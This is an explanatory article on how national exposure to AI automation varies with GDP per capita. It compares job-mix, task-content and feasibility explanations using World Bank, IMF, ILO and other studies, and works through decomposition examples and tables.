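# Exposure to AI automation across countries: how it rises with GDP per capita and what explains the differences that income leaves

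## What exposure means and three ways in which countries can differ

Automation exposure is the extent to which existing technology could take over or reduce the human labour in a task. It can be added up across tasks and workers to describe an occupation or a whole country. Most early studies covered the United States. Since 2023, several teams of economists have computed exposure for large parts of the world, prompted mainly by generative AI (software that produces text, images and code on request). They agree that rich countries have more exposed work than poor ones. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) estimate in *Disruption without Dividend?* that about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are in occupations exposed to generative AI, compared with about 15% in low-income countries.

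Income explains only part of the difference in exposure between countries. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, rate a long list of work tasks separately for each of 124 countries, and found that exposure still varies considerably within income groups, most of all among middle-income countries. Countries can differ in exposure for several reasons, and most published figures capture only some of them.

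### Tasks, occupations and income

The unit of analysis is the task, a single piece of work such as calculating the costs on a bill or dressing a wound. A job consists of many tasks, and technology usually affects only some of them. Accounting software, for example, adds up a ledger but does not persuade a late customer to pay.

Most studies take their tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each American occupation do, which skills and abilities the work requires, and how important each task is to the job. Garg and colleagues use 18,797 task statements from it. Only a few countries keep such detailed information up to date, so researchers apply the American list to other countries. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, describes this transfer as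 imperfect because people with the same job title do different things depending on their country's industries, its level of education and how much of its economy is formal. Gmyrek and colleagues avoid O*NET by using an index built from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's national list of occupations, so their results may be biased towards Polish jobs instead.

Counts of workers use a different classification, the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Its current version, ISCO-08, has four levels. For example, code 2 covers professionals, 22 health professionals, 221 medical doctors and 2211 generalist medical practitioners. The finest level has 436 occupations, but worldwide comparisons often use the 43 coarser groups at the two-digit level. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues point out in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) that group 26 includes both lawyers and musicians,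 singers and composers.

GDP per capita, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population, is a proxy for how rich the country is. Charts nearly always show it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal ratios, so the step from $1,000 to $2,000 a head is as long as the step from $30,000 to $60,000. On an ordinary scale the poor countries would crowd together at the left edge, and a straight line through the points would imply that an extra $1,000 goes with the same change in exposure in Burundi as in Luxembourg. The slope of the line on the logarithmic chart is the income gradient, which can be read as the number of points by which exposure rises each time income doubles. Some studies instead use gross national income (GNI), which adds to GDP what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. For most countries the two figures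 are close.

The World Bank also sorts countries into four income tiers. Of the 122 countries in the Atlas that have a tier, 19 are low-income, 35 lower-middle-income, 27 upper-middle-income and 41 high-income. The tiers are broad enough that two countries in the same tier can have quite different incomes, so income may still explain a difference in exposure between them.

Researchers measure how closely exposure follows income with R-squared, the share of the variation among countries that a prediction accounts for. It is 0 if the prediction is simply the average for every country and 1 if every prediction is exact. In Murugan and colleagues' data for 141 countries, predicting exposure from the logarithm of GNI gives an R-squared of 0.77, and predicting it from the share of workers in office and knowledge jobs gives 0.91. A country's residual is its actual exposure minus its predicted exposure.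 If income predicts an exposure of 40% and the actual figure is 48%, the residual is plus 8 points.

A high R-squared can still leave large residuals. Because R-squared is based on squared distances, a value of 0.77 means the typical residual is almost half as large as a country's typical distance from the average (the square root of 0.23 is 0.48). A high R-squared also does not show that higher income causes higher exposure. Schooling, internet access and office work all rise with income, and a chart of exposure against GDP per capita cannot separate their effects.

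### Exposure is not adoption, productivity or job loss

Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed when technology already on the market could do a substantial part of the core work well and cheaply enough that typical employers in the country would use less labour for it. They consider ordinary workplaces around 2026 and exclude frontier firms and isolated pilot projects. A tool that helps the worker without reducing the labour the task needs does not make the task exposed.

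Other studies use a different standard for exposure. According to the ILO's economists, exposure indices generally measure what AI could technically do, not whether automating would be profitable. The difference is greatest where wages are low, since a machine may be able to do a task but cost more than the person who does it now. The same economists also criticize the field for lacking a shared interpretation of exposure. Some researchers mean a risk of automation, others a chance for workers to produce more, and others simply a potential for change.

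Under any of these definitions, exposure describes what could be automated. Suppose payroll software could do half of a clerk's work at a price the employer would find worthwhile. That work is exposed even if the office keeps using paper for ten years. Adoption starts when the office buys and uses the software. It has to be measured separately, for example with Microsoft's estimates of the percentage of working-age people in each country who use a generative AI tool.

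A productivity gain is a further step beyond adoption, because a firm can adopt a tool and get little from it. In one well-known case, staff at a large call centre resolved 15% more issues per hour after they got a generative AI assistant. Murugan and colleagues cite this case to show what is at stake for countries such as India and the Philippines, where many people do this work. The increase in output per hour alone does not show whether the company will need fewer agents or take on more calls.

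To measure job loss, one has to look at employment. Gmyrek and colleagues report a US study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by around 13% relative to less exposed peers. By August 2026 the same three economists put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers, though their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Workers can also lose their jobs when exposure is low. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped needing typewriters. A task-by-task rating of their job would have shown low exposure up to the end, since nobody ever built a robot that repairs typewriters.

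### An identity with three parts

Once each task has a rating, a country's exposure is a matter of adding up:

**Exposure of country c = Σₒ s(o,c) × [ Σₜ w(t,o,c) × f(t,c) ]**

The index *o* runs over occupations and *t* over tasks. *s* is the share of the country's workers in occupation *o*, and *w* is the share of that occupation's work that task *t* makes up, as people in that country actually do it. *f* is feasibility, which is 1 if automating the task would work and be worth the cost in the country's ordinary workplaces, and 0 otherwise. The square bracket gives the exposed share of one occupation, and the outer sum averages these shares across occupations, weighted by how many people work in each.

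It follows that two countries can differ in job mix (*s*), in task content (*w*) or in feasibility (*f*).

Countries differ in job mix when their people work in different occupations. One country may have mostly farmers, for example, and another mostly office workers. Task content is what people in the same occupation do at work. Gmyrek and colleagues find in surveys of workers' skills that people in developing countries do substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks than people with the same occupation in rich countries. Feasibility is whether the same task can be automated in a given country's conditions. The Atlas rates keeping an engineering department's records of expenses and repairs as exposed in Algeria, because digital systems there can handle the data entry and the maintenance schedule. It rates the same task as not exposed in Guinea.

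Task content and feasibility can be hard to separate. If clerks keep paper ledgers because their office has no computer, a survey of what clerks do will show different tasks, whereas a study that rates the standard clerical task will show lower feasibility. Adding up adjustments from several studies therefore risks counting the missing computer twice.

The identity is an accounting relationship with no theory of how firms work, and it treats a job's exposure as the weighted average of its tasks' exposure. Murugan and colleagues mention a standing criticism that such averages ignore how tasks often come in chains, where one step that is hard to automate holds up all the others, so two occupations with the same average exposure may fare quite differently.

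### A worked example with two jobs

In two hypothetical countries, A and B, everyone is either an office clerk or a farmer. The exposed shares of the two jobs come from the Atlas's figures for general office clerks and market farmers in low-income and high-income countries. The clerks' shares of the workforce, 5% and 61%, are Murugan and colleagues' figures for all office and knowledge workers in Mozambique and the United States. These magnitudes are realistic, but the example doesn't describe a real pair of countries, because no rich country has 39% of its workers on farms.

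| | Clerks, share of workers | Farmers, share of workers | Clerks' work exposed | Farmers' work exposed | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 95% | 56% | 8% | 10.4% |
| A with B's job mix | 61% | 39% | 56% | 8% | 37.3% |
| A with B's feasibility | 5% | 95% | 92% | 55% | 56.9% |
| Country B | 61% | 39% | 92% | 55% | 77.6% |

The gap in exposure between A and B is about 67 points. How much of it is attributed to job mix and how much to feasibility depends on which is changed first. If A is given B's job mix first, its exposure rises from 10.4% to 37.3%, a gain of 26.9 points, and raising feasibility to B's level then adds 40.3. If feasibility is changed first, it adds 46.5 points and job mix then adds 20.7. Averaged over the two orders, job mix accounts for about 24 points of the gap and feasibility for about 43.

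The order matters because the effect of each change depends on whether the other has already happened. Moving a worker from the farm to the office raises exposure by the difference between the two jobs. That difference is 48 points with A's feasibility (56 minus 8) but 37 with B's (92 minus 55), because better conditions raise feasibility more for farm work than for office work. The change of job mix moves 56 workers in every hundred, and each move adds less exposure if feasibility has already improved. The change in feasibility adds more if it comes first, while 95% of workers are still in farming, the job where feasibility improves most.

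About 6 points of the gap therefore come from the two changes jointly, and no fact about the countries determines how to divide those points between them. Averaging over the two orders, which economists call a Shapley decomposition, is a reasonable convention that splits them evenly. It attributes 35% of this gap to job mix, but the figures from using just one order, 31% or 40%, are equally defensible.

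Task content plays no part in the example because the Atlas assigns the same tasks to an occupation in every country. Suppose instead that clerks in A spend half their time on errands that no technology can take over, and that clerks in B have no such errands. The exposed share of a clerk's job in A would then drop from 56% to 28%, but total exposure in A would fall by only 1.4 points, because one worker in twenty is a clerk. With B's job mix, the same errands would lower total exposure by 17 points. Three components can be changed in six possible orders, so the results can differ more depending on the order chosen.

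Published decompositions of AI exposure differ in what they divide. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, attribute roughly 78% of the variance in exposure across countries to task differences and 22% to job mix. Their method infers exposure from workers' answers about their tasks at work, using a measure based on American data, and has no separate term for feasibility. Their percentages therefore cannot be compared with the 24 and 43 points above as estimates of the same quantity.

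Garg and colleagues use another variant to compare women and men within countries. They calculate the contribution of job mix using each occupation's average exposure across all countries, and attribute the rest of the gap to conditions in the particular country. By this method, women's exposure to labour-replacing technology is 1.77 percentage points higher than men's, with job mix contributing 1.97 points and country conditions minus 0.20. With a common reference point, the order of the calculation no longer matters, but the results still depend on the reference point chosen.

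### A share of tasks and an average over workers

Two sorts of country figure circulate under the name of exposure, and readers easily take one for the other.

The main measure used by Garg and colleagues is the exposed-task share, the percentage of tasks on a fixed list that are exposed in a given country. It ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Each task counts once, however many people in the country do it, so the share does not depend on the country's mix of jobs. If half of China's office workers became farmers and nothing else changed, its share would still be 61.6%.

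Murugan and colleagues compute employment-weighted exposure. They give each occupational group the same score in every country and weight the scores by the country's own employment figures. The result ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. This measure leaves out feasibility, so a clerk in Burundi counts as just as exposed as a clerk in Luxembourg. It also leaves out task content, a limitation that Murugan and colleagues acknowledge.

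The nearly nineteenfold range in the Atlas and the 2.6-fold range between Burundi and Luxembourg therefore measure different things. They also differ in units and scope. The Atlas counts tasks above a threshold and includes ordinary software and machinery, while Murugan and colleagues average a score for exposure to frontier AI. Garg and colleagues combine job mix and feasibility in a supplementary exercise for 91 countries by weighting their country-specific ratings by employment. Rich countries remain more exposed on average, though some countries' figures change appreciably.

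The two-job example shows how much each design can leave out. On a fixed list with as many clerks' tasks as farmers' tasks, country A scores 32% and country B 73.5%. The job mix doesn't affect this 41.5-point gap. A study that weights by employment but uses scores from a rich country would apply B's exposed shares to both countries. A would then score 56.9% and B 77.6%, and the 20.7-point gap would come entirely from the job mix. The full gap was 67 points, and A's true exposure was 10.4%. Both methods put A far too high. The task list gives half its weight to clerical work, which one person in twenty does in A, and using fixed scores amounts to assuming that A's farmers have the same machinery and records as B's.

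## Job mix and the move out of farming

Most published exposure figures for whole countries are averages of fixed occupational scores, weighted by local employment, so they capture differences in job mix and nothing else. The method is cheap, because one team scores the occupations once and most statistical offices already count workers by occupation. Murugan and colleagues write it as

**nᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ eⱼ ÷ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ**

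Here *cᵢⱼ* is the number of people in country *i* who work in occupation *j*, and *eⱼ* is that occupation's fixed score. Dividing by total employment turns the head counts into shares, so *nᵢ* is the average score of a job in the country.

### An index for 141 countries

Murugan and colleagues take their scores from the ILO's 2025 index, published in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). The ILO team asked 1,640 workers how far generative AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model on the result to score the rest of the Polish task list. Murugan and colleagues average the scores of 427 detailed occupations into 40 groups because their employment data are no more detailed than that. The average is unweighted, so a rare occupation counts as much as a common one in the same group.

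The ILO has employment figures by occupation for 167 countries. Murugan and colleagues drop six because the data are unreliable, and 20 more because the figures follow an older classification or are too coarse. Most of the figures for the remaining 141 countries date from 2024 or 2025. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing. China is the most serious gap, because it has one of the world's two largest workforces and hundreds of millions of its people have left farming within two generations.

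Luxembourg has the highest exposure in the index because of its banks and insurers. Business and administration professionals and their associates account for 38.7% of the country's total, and legal, social and cultural professionals for another 10%. Singapore's exposure is almost as high, at 0.37, with more managers and technical staff. White-collar workers (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) make up 73.8% of its workforce. Burundi has the lowest exposure, 0.14, and a white-collar share of 3.1%.

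Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers contribute about 0.10 of Burundi's index value of 0.144, or 69%. Their score must therefore be at least 0.10, and a country where everyone did this work would still get that much. Ratios between countries depend on this floor. Singapore's index value is about twice Ethiopia's (0.368 against 0.177). Gmyrek and colleagues start from the same ILO scores but count only jobs in occupations above a cutoff. They find about a third of jobs exposed in Singapore and 10% or less in Ethiopia, a ratio of more than three.

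The choice among recent sets of scores hardly changes how countries rank. Murugan and colleagues recalculated the index with two American alternatives, including the widely used scores for large language models that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Both versions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original index. However, all of these scores describe recent AI, and scores for older technology give a very different ranking.

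Job mix also produces differences in exposure within countries. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with usable data, because more of them work in offices and shops. In the Philippines, the index is 0.296 for women and 0.221 for men. Men are more exposed in India and Pakistan, where more working women are on farms or in household enterprises. In India, the index is 0.224 for men and 0.200 for women. These gaps are between men and women in the same country, so differences in national income cannot explain them.

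### How much of the 91% is arithmetic

The index is about 0.025 higher for each doubling of national income per head. Income alone explains 77% of the variation in the index, and the white-collar share of jobs alone explains 91%. Together they explain 93%, so income adds little to what the white-collar share already explains.

The 91% partly reflects how the index is built. The index is a weighted sum of employment shares, and the white-collar share is the sum of some of those shares. If all white-collar occupations had one score and all other occupations had another, the white-collar share would predict exposure exactly. The figure is below 100% only because scores vary within each group and countries differ in their mix of occupations within it.

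The published slope (0.242) and Burundi's published residual imply that the fitted line is roughly 0.183 plus 0.242 times the white-collar share. Applied to five countries, it gives:

| Country | White-collar share | Exposure predicted from it | Exposure in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 3.1% | 0.191 | 0.144 |
| Mozambique | 5% | 0.195 | 0.162 |
| India | 14% | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| United States | 61% | 0.331 | 0.323 |
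| Singapore | 73.8% | 0.362 | 0.368 |

The line fits India, the United States and Singapore well but is far off for Burundi and Mozambique, where most workers without white-collar jobs are farmers. A country with the same white-collar share but more shopkeepers would score higher. When Murugan and colleagues count sales workers as white-collar, the share of variation explained rises from 91% to 96%.

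They reach 97% with another predictor, the difference between the cognitive and physical demands of a country's jobs, and conclude that this difference is the main driver of exposure. That figure is even more circular, because they built the predictor from the ten job characteristics that correlate most strongly with the exposure scores, such as working with computers and trunk strength. They then weighted these characteristics by the same employment shares.

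The 77% for income is an empirical finding, since the formula does not include income. But because occupation scores are fixed, it can only reflect the fact that rich countries employ more people in high-scoring occupations. Adding the white-collar share to the regression reduces the coefficient on income from 0.036 to 0.009. This does not show that job mix matters more than tools or working methods, because the index does not measure those.

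### From the farm to the office

The usual explanation of the income gradient is structural transformation, the movement of workers from farming into manufacturing and services as an economy develops. The argument needs three premises:

- Development takes workers out of farming.
- The jobs that replace farm work consist largely of handling information.
- AI can do more of the work in information jobs than in farm jobs.

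If all three hold, exposure rises with income even where technology and working methods are identical.

The evidence that development takes workers out of farming is very strong. The United States had 12 million farmworkers in 1910 and 700,000 a century later, in a population more than three times as large, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*. Countries at different income levels today show the same pattern. Skilled agricultural workers make up 73% of employment in Mozambique, 35% in India and 0.4% in the United States. (The international classification puts hired farm labourers in a separate group, so these figures understate farm work.)

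The premise that the new jobs handle information is weaker. Farming's share of the workforce is 38 points lower in India than in Mozambique, but the white-collar share is only 9 points higher. The other 29 points are in sales, services, crafts, transport and manual labour, including some hired labour on farms. The white-collar share is 47 points higher in the United States than in India, which is more than the difference in farming's share. Exposure tracks the white-collar share more closely than farming's share. It is 0.055 higher in India than in Mozambique and 0.106 higher in the United States than in India, although farming's share falls by a similar amount in both comparisons. This suggests that the early stages of the move out of farming add rather little exposure, but comparing three countries doesn't show how any one of them changes over time, and India in 2060 may look nothing like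 the United States now.

Changes over time show the same pattern. The World Bank found that between about 1995 and 2012, high-skilled jobs (managers, professionals and technicians) and low-skilled jobs (services, sales and elementary work) both grew as a share of employment in most of the developing countries it studied. The share of middle-skilled jobs, which include clerks, craft workers and machine operators, shrank. World Bank economists estimated that the share of routine work fell by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year. So some of the growth was in information work, but clerical support work, the kind most exposed to generative AI, was in the group that shrank.

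China was an exception because mechanised farming there had increased the share of routine mid-level work. This makes its absence from the index a greater limitation.

Southeast Asia has moved a long way towards industry and services, but most of its jobs are not exposed to AI. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported ILO estimates for the ASEAN countries, which range from rich Singapore to poor Myanmar. Across the group, 22.9% of workers were in occupations that AI could partly automate or assist, and about 67% were in occupations with no identified exposure.

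Exposure differs much less between poor and rich countries among college graduates than among all workers. Gmyrek and colleagues find that 32.5% of graduates in low-income countries work in exposed occupations, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries. That gap is about 5 percentage points, while the gap among all workers is about 17. Graduates in poor countries do much the same kinds of jobs, by title, as graduates in rich ones, but there are far fewer of them.

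The same economists warn that workers in poorer countries may not be able to keep moving from farming into office work. Clerical work has historically given many people, particularly women, a way into good jobs, and AI could eliminate clerical jobs before poorer countries have created many of them. They call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialization, in which countries lose factory work before they become rich. If they are right, exposure could rise less as poor countries develop than today's differences between rich and poor countries suggest.

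The remaining premise is that information jobs have higher AI exposure scores than farm jobs. This holds for generative AI, according to a Centre for European Policy Studies review of twelve exposure studies, cited by Gmyrek and colleagues. The studies of generative AI in that review consistently find that clerical, professional and managerial jobs are the most exposed, whereas earlier or broader studies emphasised lower-skilled manual jobs.

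### When poor countries came out more exposed

With only two kinds of work, the role of the scores is easy to see. If *F* is the share of workers in farming, exposure is

**n = e(other) − F × [e(other) − e(farm)]**

As a country grows richer, the share of its workers in farming, *F*, falls. Exposure then rises with income if other work scores higher than farming, and falls with income if farming scores higher.

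In 2016 the World Bank estimated that exposure to automation falls as countries get richer. It took the probabilities of computerisation that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated for each occupation in 2013, and weighted them by employment in each country. By this measure, about two-thirds of jobs in the developing world were susceptible to automation. In the Bank's chart of 42 entries, Cambodia, Nepal and Ethiopia are at the top, and the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is fourth from the bottom.

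These numbers soon became well known. *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift?* (Edwards, 2016) reported that the Bank's president had said at its annual meetings that automation threatened 69% of jobs in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017) applied the two-thirds figure to Africa.

Ethiopia's 85% must come mainly from farming. If two-thirds of Ethiopian workers farm, farm work would need an average probability of at least 77% to produce that total, even if every other job had a probability of 100%. Murugan and colleagues use essentially the same formula but place Ethiopia near the bottom of their index, because subsistence farming scores so low for generative AI.

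The Bank's explanation for the higher share of susceptible jobs in poor countries was that many of these jobs had already disappeared in rich ones. Exposure to an old technology can therefore fall as income rises. American farms, for example, lost most of their workers long before anyone computed an exposure score, and people who have left farming no longer count as exposed to tractors. Generative AI is too new to have eliminated office jobs in rich countries in the same way, so the jobs it can affect still exist. Structural transformation is thus compatible with exposure either rising or falling with income, depending on what the technology can do and how long it has been in use.

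The World Bank did not expect poor countries to lose jobs first, because only about a third of urban jobs in its sample of developing countries involved any computer or communications technology, and low wages made investment in machines less profitable. It therefore published a second, lower set of estimates, adjusted for the time that earlier technologies had taken to reach poorer countries. The adjustment covers only delays in adoption. The Bank discusses low wages in the text, but its note on method gives no separate correction for them. *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that about 14.2% of jobs in rich economies are at risk, more than three times the share elsewhere.

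### The IMF and ILO estimates

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was among the first to use detailed employment data to compare exposure to AI in rich and poorer countries. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) uses surveys of individual workers in the United States, Britain, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, covering more than 400 occupations. It uses scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which measure how much AI's capabilities overlap with the abilities an occupation requires. Surgeons and judges can score high, but a high score does not imply that AI will replace them.

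The two rich countries were more exposed, mainly because they employ more professionals and managers. India's exposure was low because so many of its workers farm. The differences between countries shrank when Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF adjusted for occupations in which AI is more likely to assist workers, but the rich countries remained more exposed. They note that the comparison considers only job mix and leaves out infrastructure and differences in what people in the same occupation do.

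In a further IMF study in 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole world. They found that about 60% of employment is exposed in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, and officials still quote these figures. The Hinrich Foundation's *What are the implications of AI-driven automation on employment and economic growth* attributes the lower shares in poorer countries to their mix of occupations.

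In October 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put exposure to AI at 60% in advanced economies and 23% in low-income countries. According to allAfrica (2026), she attributed the lower figure to slower adoption of AI in poor countries. That explanation does not fit the 2023 study's method, which uses no information on adoption.

The ILO's first index, from 2023, sorted occupations by whether generative AI was more likely to automate the job or to augment the worker, and placed many that fell in between in a category called the "big unknown". The 2025 version replaced this with graded categories based on an occupation's average score and how much the scores of its tasks vary. Under the new index, one in four jobs worldwide is in an exposed occupation (UN News, *AI threatens one in four jobs*, 2025). The share is 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income, 20%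 in lower-middle-income and 11% in low-income countries.

The ILO's current figures for the top and bottom tiers, about 32% and 15%, come from Gmyrek and colleagues (March 2026). They use the 2025 scores and detailed surveys for 50 countries. For other countries, they fill in the missing detail from a similar country, matched on broad job mix, income, internet use, population and region. The sample covers 135 countries and 67% of world employment but has no detailed survey data for China.

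| Estimate | What the score measures | Rich countries | Poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2016 | Probability of computerisation | Lower than in developing countries | About 67% across the developing world |
| IMF, 2024 | Overlap between AI and the abilities a job needs | 60% | 26% |
| ILO, 2025 | How far generative AI could automate a job's tasks | 34% | 11% |
| ILO, 2026 | The same scores as in 2025 | About 32% | About 15% |

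The IMF's percentages are higher than the ILO's because the two organisations use different scores and draw the line between exposed and unexposed jobs in different places. Neither the IMF's 60% nor the ILO's 34% is the true share of exposed jobs in rich countries. The ratio between rich and poor countries is easier to compare. It is 2.3 for the IMF, 3.1 for the ILO in 2025 and 2.1 for the ILO in 2026. The ILO's occupational scores did not change between its two estimates, so the fall must come from the employment data, the choice of countries or how they were averaged. Employment data are poorest in the countries where the estimates changed most.

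Garg and colleagues compare the fixed-score method with their own ratings, which differ by country. They weight the scores of Felten and his co-authors by employment in 91 countries and compare the results with the share of tasks that the Atlas rates as AI-material, meaning that automating the task depends on a trained model. The correlation is 0.74, which they take as a sign that employment weighting explains part of the ordering of countries. A simpler explanation is that both measures rise with income, since a country's job mix cannot directly affect the AI-material share if that share counts each task once, as the Atlas's main measure does. A correlation of 0.74 also means that the two measures share only about 55% of their variation, so fixed scores miss much of what the country-specific ratings capture.

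An exposure index can also weight occupations by pay instead of head count. White-collar workers are 14% of the Indian workforce but earn 30.4% of all wages, according to Murugan and colleagues. In the United States they are 61% of workers and earn 74.2% of wages. Weighting by pay would put a larger part of the Indian economy in exposed occupations.

### Exposure through remittances

A country's income can also depend on jobs abroad, which its own employment figures leave out. Murugan and colleagues consider remittances, the money that migrants send home to their families. If AI reduced migrants' earnings in a highly exposed country, their families in a less exposed one would lose income even if nobody there had a job that AI could do.

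Murugan and colleagues use Tajikistan as their main example. Its direct exposure is 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of the countries in the index. In 2024 it received $6.8 billion in remittances, equal to 47.9% of its GDP. About 79% of the money comes from Russia, according to World Bank estimates for 2021, the latest available by country. Exposure is 0.298 in Russia and 0.333 in Germany, another source of remittances. Adjusting for remittances raises Tajikistan's exposure to 0.300, higher than in three-quarters of countries. Adjusted exposure is also higher than direct exposure in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of GDP, including Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, which get more than 80% of their remittances from the United States.

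The channel is plausible, but 0.300 looks too high for Tajikistan as a whole and is slightly above Russia's own figure. Weighting remittances at 48% and domestic jobs at 52% would give about 0.26. The average reaches 0.300 only if nearly all the weight goes to the countries the money comes from, so the number seems to measure the exposure of Tajikistan's remittances rather than its total income. Murugan and colleagues give no formula that would confirm this or rule it out.

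The calculation also treats migrants as if they had the average job of the country they work in. Many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites and in other manual jobs, which are much less exposed to AI than the average job there. Their earnings may be safer from AI than Russia's figure suggests, although a slump in the Russian economy would reduce them whatever its cause.

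## Different tasks and tools under the same job title

People with the same job title can do different work in different countries. One accountant may spend the day in spreadsheets and email, while another, in a poorer country, writes up paper ledgers and carries receipts to the tax office. A shop manager may plan orders with stock-control software or spend the morning unloading a van. AI can do more of the screen work than of the errands or unloading. If an average uses the same score for a job in every country, and that score is based on how the job is done in rich countries, it will overstate exposure in poorer ones.

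Two teams have tried to correct for differences in work under the same job title, using surveys that ask workers what they do. Lewandowski and colleagues rebuilt an exposure index from the answers. Gmyrek and colleagues kept the ILO's fixed scores and corrected them separately for internet access and task content. Both conclude that exposure rises more steeply with income than it does under fixed scores.

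### From survey answers to exposure scores

Lewandowski and colleagues start from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that the IMF also used. It links ten AI capabilities, such as image recognition and language modelling, to 52 human abilities, and O*NET records how much each American occupation needs each ability. For other countries, the team uses the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests adults' literacy and numeracy and asks how often they do particular tasks at work.

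The United States has both sources, so the team used American data to translate one into the other. For each ability, they ran a regression on up to 4,700 American workers, predicting how much a worker's occupation needs the ability from the worker's own answers. They used 18 questions in all, between three and eight per ability. The questions cover such things as giving presentations, solving problems that take half an hour of thought, doing long physical work and using email. They dropped 17 abilities that scored low both on exposure to AI and on how well the answers predicted them. With the remaining 35, a worker's exposure is

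**AIEᵢ = (1/N) × Σⱼ Aⱼ × [ Σₙ βⱼₙ Qᵢₙ ]**

*Q* is the worker's answers, and *β* is the American coefficients that convert them into an estimate of how much the job uses ability *j*. *A* is that ability's exposure to AI, and *N* is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. For example, compared with never using email, using it daily adds 0.192 to a worker's estimate for written comprehension and subtracts 0.102 from the estimate for static strength (lifting and pushing). Written comprehension has an AI exposure score of 0.64 and static strength 0.28, so people who email every day are rated as more exposed.

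Across American occupations, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the original index. Lewandowski and colleagues then applied the American coefficients to workers in 53 countries. Most of the data came from PIAAC, but they used STEP, a similar 2012–2014 World Bank survey of city dwellers, for 12 low- and middle-income countries, and a survey of urban workers for China.

The method assumes that differences between American occupations also describe differences between countries within one occupation. American managers email more than American cleaners and need more deductive reasoning, so a Kenyan manager who never sends email scores a little more like a cleaner. That may be right if the manager's job involves less analysis, but it is wrong if the manager reasons just as hard on paper or over the phone.

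### Job mix against task content

Lewandowski and colleagues find that workers in low-income countries are roughly 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than workers in high-income ones. A US standard deviation measures how much exposure varies among American workers. If that exposure follows a bell curve, a worker 0.8 standard deviations below the American average would rank at about the 21st percentile in the United States. With the original fixed scores, the least developed countries in the sample are only about 0.5 standard deviations below the United States, which corresponds to the 31st percentile.

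The split of 78% to 22% between task content and job mix comes from a calculation with three terms. Differences in tasks within occupations account for 78%, differences in job mix for 31%, and an interaction between the two for minus 9%. The interaction is negative because managers, professionals and technicians, whose exposure in poor countries is furthest below the American level, are also scarce there. The 22% is the 31% less the 9%. Subtracting the 9 points from the task term instead would be just as reasonable and would give 69% for tasks and 31% for job mix, so task content is the larger part either way.

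However, the calculation leaves out farmers. STEP did not survey rural areas, so Lewandowski and colleagues removed skilled agricultural workers from every country to keep the samples comparable. The job mixes of rich and poor countries differ most in farming, so job mix would probably account for a larger share if farmers were included.

The 0.5 and 0.8 figures also seem inconsistent with the 78%. If job mix alone produces a gap of 0.5 and the full gap is 0.8, tasks seem to add only 0.3, or less than 40% of the total. One possible reason is that the fixed index gives all workers in an occupation the same score. Americans therefore differ less on it, so half a standard deviation may be a smaller distance than on the survey-based index. The 78% also refers to variance across all the surveyed countries, most of which are rich. For the poorest countries in the sample, the share due to tasks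 is less certain than it would appear from a single percentage.

High-skilled occupations vary most in task content between countries. The exposure of managers, professionals and technicians rises clearly with GDP per capita. Clerks are the most exposed group at every income level, and their exposure is fairly flat until it jumps in the richest countries, particularly in Scandinavia. Exposure has no consistent relationship with income among cleaners, labourers and other elementary workers. Giving each occupation the same score in every country is therefore less accurate for an accountant in a poor country than for a clerk or a cleaner.

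### Computers and schooling

Lewandowski and colleagues next ask which characteristics of workers and countries are associated with high exposure. Their main variable is information and communications technology (ICT) intensity, which they measure as the share of workers in a country's sector who use a computer. That share is 75% in the United States and 58% in China. A difference of this size is associated with 0.10 more exposure, about 15% of the exposure gap between the two countries. Exposure also rises with education and skills. Among workers in the same occupation, those at the highest literacy levels score 0.13 higher than those at level 2, and those with tertiary education score 0.40 higher than those with only primary schooling.

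They then divide the variance between countries among these characteristics. The result depends partly on which indicator of national development they include:

| Share of variance between countries (%) | With GDP per capita | With the Human Capital Index |
|---|---|---|
| ICT intensity | 41.0 | 24.0 |
| Workers' education, literacy, age and sex | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Occupation | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| Firm characteristics | 3.2 | 5.3 |
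| National development indicator | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| Time trend | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Total explained | 84.5 | 85.7 |

GDP per capita contributes almost nothing once the other variables are in the model. Income may still affect exposure through computers and schooling, which rich countries can afford more of. If the World Bank's Human Capital Index, which combines schooling, test scores and health, replaces GDP, the share of ICT intensity falls to 24%. The two human capital rows then add up to 32.4%, more than ICT. Computer use and national levels of schooling rise together, so their effects are hard to separate in a single cross-section of countries. Lewandowski and colleagues say that the regressions do not show causal effects.

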